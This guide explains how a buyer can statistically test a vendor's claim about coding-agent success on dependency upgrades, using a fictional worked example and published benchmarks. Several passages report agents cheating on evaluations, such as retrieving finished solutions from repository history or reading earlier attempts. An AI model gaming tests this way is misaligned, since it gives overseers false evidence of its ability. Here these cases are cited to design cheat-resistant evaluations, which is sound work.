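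A company that builds agents for one industry benefits if buyers believe that general agents can't do the work, and a consultancy can charge for choosing suitable tasks. Oliver Wyman's article goes on to recommend a four-phase path to using agents. OpenAI has the opposite interest because it sells general agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the October figures show agents completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both can be true because the intern works under direction, though a buyer who remembered only "a few days" would expect too much.

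### Results that would settle the claim

Length and breadth need separate tests. A tester can draw short and long tickets of one kind, and short and long tickets of many kinds, then run the same general agent on all four groups. These invented results show what to look for:

| Tickets | If length is the problem | If breadth is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Short, one kind | 96% | 96% |
| Short, many kinds | 95% | 70% |
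| Long, one kind | 62% | 94% |
| Long, many kinds | 60% | 68% |

If the middle column applies, the buyer should divide long jobs into shorter ones and check the work after each. A specialised agent would help only if it were better at long jobs. If the right-hand column applies, the buyer should restrict the agent to the kind of work it does well, or prepare it for other kinds.

To test the claim for a type of work such as web-service maintenance, the buyer first sets the required success rate, say 95%, and defines the narrow and broad ranges of tickets. A random sample of 300 tickets from the broad range is often enough for a clear result. If a general agent resolves 294 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 96% to 99%, which refutes the claim that only narrow agents can reach 95% on this work. If it resolves 270, the interval is about 86% to 93%, so this agent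 falls short.

The claim is confirmed only if the specialised agent reaches 95% on its narrow range and several leading general agents, given as much preparation, miss that target on the broad range. If the specialised agent misses it too, the work may be too hard for current agents, however narrow they are.

A test result applies only to the models and harnesses tested. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October 2026. At the current rate in METR's measurements, the length of task that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year. Their judgement is improving too. METR's staff rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were using models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, so their step limits can't show what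 agents could do at the end of 2026. A vendor who says that only narrow agents are reliable should name the models it tested and the month of the test, and repeat the test when a new generation comes out.

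## A complete test of one vendor claim

Suppose a vendor advertises, "Our agent completes 95% of dependency upgrades without help." A software firm with 300 private repositories wants to know whether this would hold for its own code. The vendor, the firm and their results are fictional, but the test follows methods that companies and researchers have published.

### Scope, success and decision rule

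A dependency is a library that a program uses but other people maintain. When its maintainers release a new version, the firm has to upgrade to get the latest bug and security fixes. Often this only requires changing a version number, which needs no AI. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes a system that automatically updated version numbers across the company's code before the company had a coding agent. If 80% of the firm's upgrades are this simple and an agent completes all of them, it can fail a quarter of the rest and still succeed on 95% overall. The firm therefore tests only upgrades that break its code.

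In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) collected 203 such upgrades from public projects. In one of them, a new version of glob, a JavaScript library for finding files, renamed its main function, so a developer had to change the program's calls to it. The best of ten combinations of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, completed 49.3% of the upgrades. The same model completed only 34.5% in another harness. Newer models would probably do better, but 95% looks ambitious given these results.

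Before any run, the firm and the vendor sign this plan:

> We will test version 5.3 of the agent on library upgrades from the past twelve months in our private repositories, using only upgrades that broke the build or a test and required somebody to change our code. A run succeeds if the program uses the requested version, our hidden tests pass and a reviewer finds no fault that would break the program. Each run may take up to one hour and cost up to $4, with no human help. Runs that time out, crash or hand the task back count as failures. The claim stands if the 95% confidence interval for the success rate in repositories the vendor has not seen includes 95% and starts above 85%. It fails if the whole interval is below 95%. In any other case, we will test 60 more upgrades and apply the same rule to all 120. We will pay extra for the vendor's setup only if the interval for its gain over a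 plain setup in those repositories is entirely above zero.

Sixty upgrades are too few to reliably distinguish a 95% success rate from a 90% one. An agent with a true success rate of 90% could easily get any of the three verdicts.

### Tasks from the firm's own merged changes

The firm takes its tasks from changes that its engineers merged over the past year. Each change comes with a human solution, and many come with tests.

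In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues describe how the data company Databricks built a test this way to compare the quality and cost of coding agents. The team selected recent human-written changes that had good tests and affected only a few modules. They rewrote each change's description as a goal and removed anything that revealed the solution. They hid the tests from the agents and checked every task by hand. Some tests accepted only one exact wording of the output, so the team rewrote them to check the program's behaviour. They ran the agents in their standard setups and judged success only by the hidden tests.

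Claude Opus 4.8 completed 87% of the tasks at $1.94 each. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 81% at $2.09 each. Its price per token is lower, but it used almost twice as many tokens. In early experiments, some scores looked suspiciously high. Gaba and colleagues found from the logs that agents could find the finished change in the repository's history, so they cut off access to it during runs.

The Databricks account gives neither the number of tasks nor margins of error, so readers can't tell whether the six-point difference between the models is due to chance. The 87% applies only to self-contained changes with good tests, and the company's other work may be harder.

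The fictional firm draws three sets of 60 tasks:

| Set | Where the tasks come from | What the vendor has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar upgrades | Upgrades that resemble the vendor's published examples | The code, the tasks and the human solutions |
| Unseen upgrades | A random sample of in-scope upgrades from other repositories | Nothing |
| Other work | A random sample of 30 bug fixes and 30 small features | Nothing |

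Each of the 180 tasks comes from a different repository, so no single project can decide the result.

To make sure that an upgrade task is sound, the firm uses a check from Luo and colleagues. It runs the tests on four versions of the code:

| Library | Human repair | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | No | Existing tests pass |
| New | No | Hidden tests fail |
| New | Yes | Hidden tests pass |
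| Old | Yes | Hidden tests fail |

The last row rules out tasks that an agent could pass without upgrading the library.

Luo and colleagues kept only 203 of 4,660 candidates in their benchmark. At that rate, the firm would need about 2,750 past upgrades to get 120 tasks. It can keep many more of them by repairing the tests by hand, as Databricks did. Tasks from merged changes leave out upgrades that engineers tried and abandoned, so the measured success rate will probably be somewhat too high.

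### Running and grading 1,800 attempts

The vendor has six weeks to prepare its agent with the familiar upgrades, then hands over a finished version. The firm compares this version with a plain setup that uses the same model in its provider's standard harness.

The plain harness has to be good, or the tailoring will seem to help more than it does. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on real requests from developers at Meta. Adding notes about Meta's code raised the success rate by 6.4 points in a harness with few tools, but did not help in one with about three times as many.

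Both setups attempt every task five times, which makes 1,800 runs. The limit of $4 per run caps the cost at $7,200. Databricks paid roughly $2 per task for Opus 4.8, and at that rate the total would be about $3,600. The firm records all versions and settings and changes nothing until the last run ends. It runs the two setups in a random order so that a slow day at the model's provider affects both.

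Every run starts from a fresh copy of the code, because each task has ten attempts and the agent could otherwise read the history left by earlier ones. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage this way in some internal tests. The agent can download libraries and read their upgrade guides, as an engineer would, but it can't access the firm's later code.

Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* shows why private code needs this protection too. Superconductor, which sells such tests, found that agents had retrieved the finished solution in 49 of 339 runs on its own code. After it blocked the agents' routes to the solutions and repeated the runs, the top-ranked agent fell to eighth place.

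The hidden tests grade all 1,800 runs. An engineer then reviews the ten patches for each task together with the human repair, in random order and with nothing to identify their source. Many of the patches will be nearly identical, so half an hour per task, or 90 hours in total, may be enough. The engineer also guesses which setup wrote each patch. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the review was not really blind.

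Reviewers fail a patch only for faults that would break the program. If they also judged style, even good engineers might not reach 95%, since the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human repairs. Reviewers should look especially for half-finished upgrades, which Luo and colleagues found in 36.5% of 1,262 failed runs, more than any other problem. In one case, a library had switched its ID numbers to a larger number format. Two agents updated part of the program but left another part converting the numbers back to the old format.

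Hidden tests caught that mistake, but a firm's own tests may miss others. Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from Spotify about an automated upgrade that passed the company's safety checks but failed after deployment.

### Reading the results

| | Familiar upgrades | Unseen upgrades | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's setup | 95% | 81% | 42% |
| Plain setup | 78% | 76% | 60% |
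| Gain from tailoring | 17 points | 5 points | −18 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | 9 to 25 | −3 to 13 | −26 to −10 |

The intervals assume that the gains on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points in each set.

The vendor's agent succeeded in 285 of 300 runs on familiar upgrades, which matches the claimed 95%. It succeeded in 243 of 300 runs (81%) on unseen upgrades, with an interval of 72% to 90%. The whole interval is below 95%, so the claim fails under the plan.

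The vendor's setup did 14 points worse on the unseen upgrades than on the familiar ones. The plain setup did only 2 points worse, which suggests that harder upgrades account for about 2 of the 14 points. The remaining 12 points are the adaptation gap. Tailoring added 17 points on familiar upgrades and 5 on unseen ones, so 12 of the 17 points did not carry over. The interval for the gap is 1 to 23 points, so the firm can be fairly confident that some of the gain did not carry over, but the share is very uncertain.

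The 5-point gain on unseen upgrades could be due to chance, so under the plan the firm won't pay extra for the vendor's setup. The tailoring may still help a little. The firm would need about 280 unseen upgrades to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point gain.

A small gain would match what Luo and colleagues found when they gave agents general instructions for upgrades, such as reading the library's migration guide and updating all the affected code. Success rates started at about 49% and rose by roughly 7 percentage points in one harness and 3 in another, which are relative gains of 15.0% and 6.1%. The instructions were a response to failures on the same benchmark, so they might help less with other upgrades.

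On other work, the vendor's setup scored 42%, while the same model scored 60% in the plain setup, without the vendor's preparation. This doesn't count against a claim about upgrades, but the firm should not give this agent any other tickets. If the vendor had tested only its own product, it might have concluded from the 42% that agents in general are bad at ordinary maintenance. The plain setup also did worse on other work than on upgrades, though the other tasks may have been harder.

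The repeated runs show how the vendor's failures on unseen upgrades were distributed:

| Successes in five runs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of upgrades | 42 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The claim would still fail if the agent could retry. Even if somebody always picked the best of five attempts at each upgrade, the agent would complete only 54 of the 60 upgrades, or 90%.

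### The vendor's objections

The vendor may argue that the firm configured the agent badly, and such mistakes can have large effects. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results. Among other faults, the grader marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991. After researchers fixed such errors and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

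To avoid this dispute, the vendor should install the agent and approve a few practice runs before the test. The 95% score on the familiar upgrades also suggests that the installation works, since the same one was used for both sets of tasks. If the firm still finds a specific fault in the logs, such as a blocked download in some of the unseen repositories, it should fix the fault and repeat the affected tasks with both setups.

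The vendor may also say the tasks were unrepresentative. The firm drew the unseen upgrades at random from its own code, so they represent the work it wants done, though perhaps not the work of the vendor's other customers. Individual tasks can still be faulty, as OpenAI found with many of the tasks it audited. By Anthropic's standard, two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether a solution passes. Anthropic also warns that a task is usually broken if a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts.

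The six upgrades that the vendor's agent never completed therefore need to be checked for faults. If all six were faulty, the agent's success rate would be 243 of 270 runs, or 90%, with an interval of 84% to 96%. The verdict would change from "fails" to "undecided", and the firm would have to test 60 more upgrades. Two engineers should review the six, mixed with upgrades that the agent completed, without knowing which ones it completed. If the plain setup completed any of the six, that upgrade was possible.

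The vendor may have released a new version by the time the results are ready. The old result still applies to the version the firm would have bought, but the vendor can fairly ask for a new test. Running both setups five times on 60 fresh upgrades would cost about $1,200, plus the reviewers' time.

The new tasks should be as long and difficult as the work the firm wants done, or the firm may miss a real improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code review company that was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its one-shot coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks.

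### What to put in the contract

The firm can describe the result in the contract like this:

> In a test on 60 upgrades that broke existing code, in repositories new to the agent, version 5.3 completed 81% without help (95% confidence interval: 72% to 90%).

The contract should not say that the agent completes 95% of upgrades in repositories the vendor has prepared for. The vendor had already worked on the familiar upgrades, so the test provides no evidence about new upgrades in the same repositories. Testing those would require a fourth set of tasks.

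A guaranteed minimum success rate has to allow for chance. Suppose the firm checks 60 new upgrades each quarter, with one run per upgrade. An agent with a true success rate of 81% would score below 75% in about 1 of every 10 quarters, and below 70% in about 1 of every 70. The vendor would therefore rarely miss a 70% guarantee by chance alone. The contract should also repeat the plan's definitions of scope and success, restrict the agent to upgrades, and require notice before the vendor changes the model, harness, tools or permissions.

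Any of these changes is a reason to test again, and so is a change in the firm's own work, such as a new programming language. Otherwise, testing twice a year is sensible while models improve this quickly. After a small update, the firm can first rerun the 42 upgrades that succeeded every time. Anthropic calls such a collection a regression suite and expects a score of nearly 100% on it. To estimate the success rate again, the firm needs new tasks.

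Old tasks may also stop working. Jha and colleagues report that command-line tools in large company codebases can expire after 30 to 365 days, and that code search covers mainly the latest code, so their method regularly replaces tasks instead of keeping a fixed set.

### A version for a small team

A team of five engineers probably can't spend 90 hours on reviews. It can instead run the vendor's agent once on each of 30 recent upgrades that broke the team's code and that the vendor hasn't seen, and reject the 95% claim if five or more runs fail.

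| Agent's true success rate | Chance that the team rejects the claim |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 81% | 70% |
| 70% | 97% |

Running the agent costs about $60 at $2 per run, but most of the expense is paying an engineer for the few days needed to prepare the tasks and review the patches. The test will rarely reject a true claim, but if the agent's actual success rate is 81%, it will fail to reject the claim three times in ten. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks a good start for teams that are developing an agent, because early changes tend to have effects large enough to detect with a small sample.

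The team can also run the plain setup on the same 30 upgrades, but the margin of error for the gain would be about 15 points, so a gain of 17 points would be barely detectable and one of 5 points would not be. Without testing familiar upgrades, the team can't measure the adaptation gap, and without testing work outside the scope, it would miss the 18-point loss there. With one run per task, it also can't tell whether the agent always fails an upgrade or failed it by chance.

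Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* describes a real test of about this size, with 36 tasks based on one service's history. Fullscript ran each task once per setup and found that the noise between single runs was larger than the differences between models. With the same model, one harness completed 18 tasks and a second completed 22. Their results differed on only six tasks, and the second harness did better on five of them. Two equally good harnesses would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The difference in cost was much clearer, at $35.28 for the first harness and $22.66 for the second. When success rates are this close, a small team can reasonably choose the cheaper setup.
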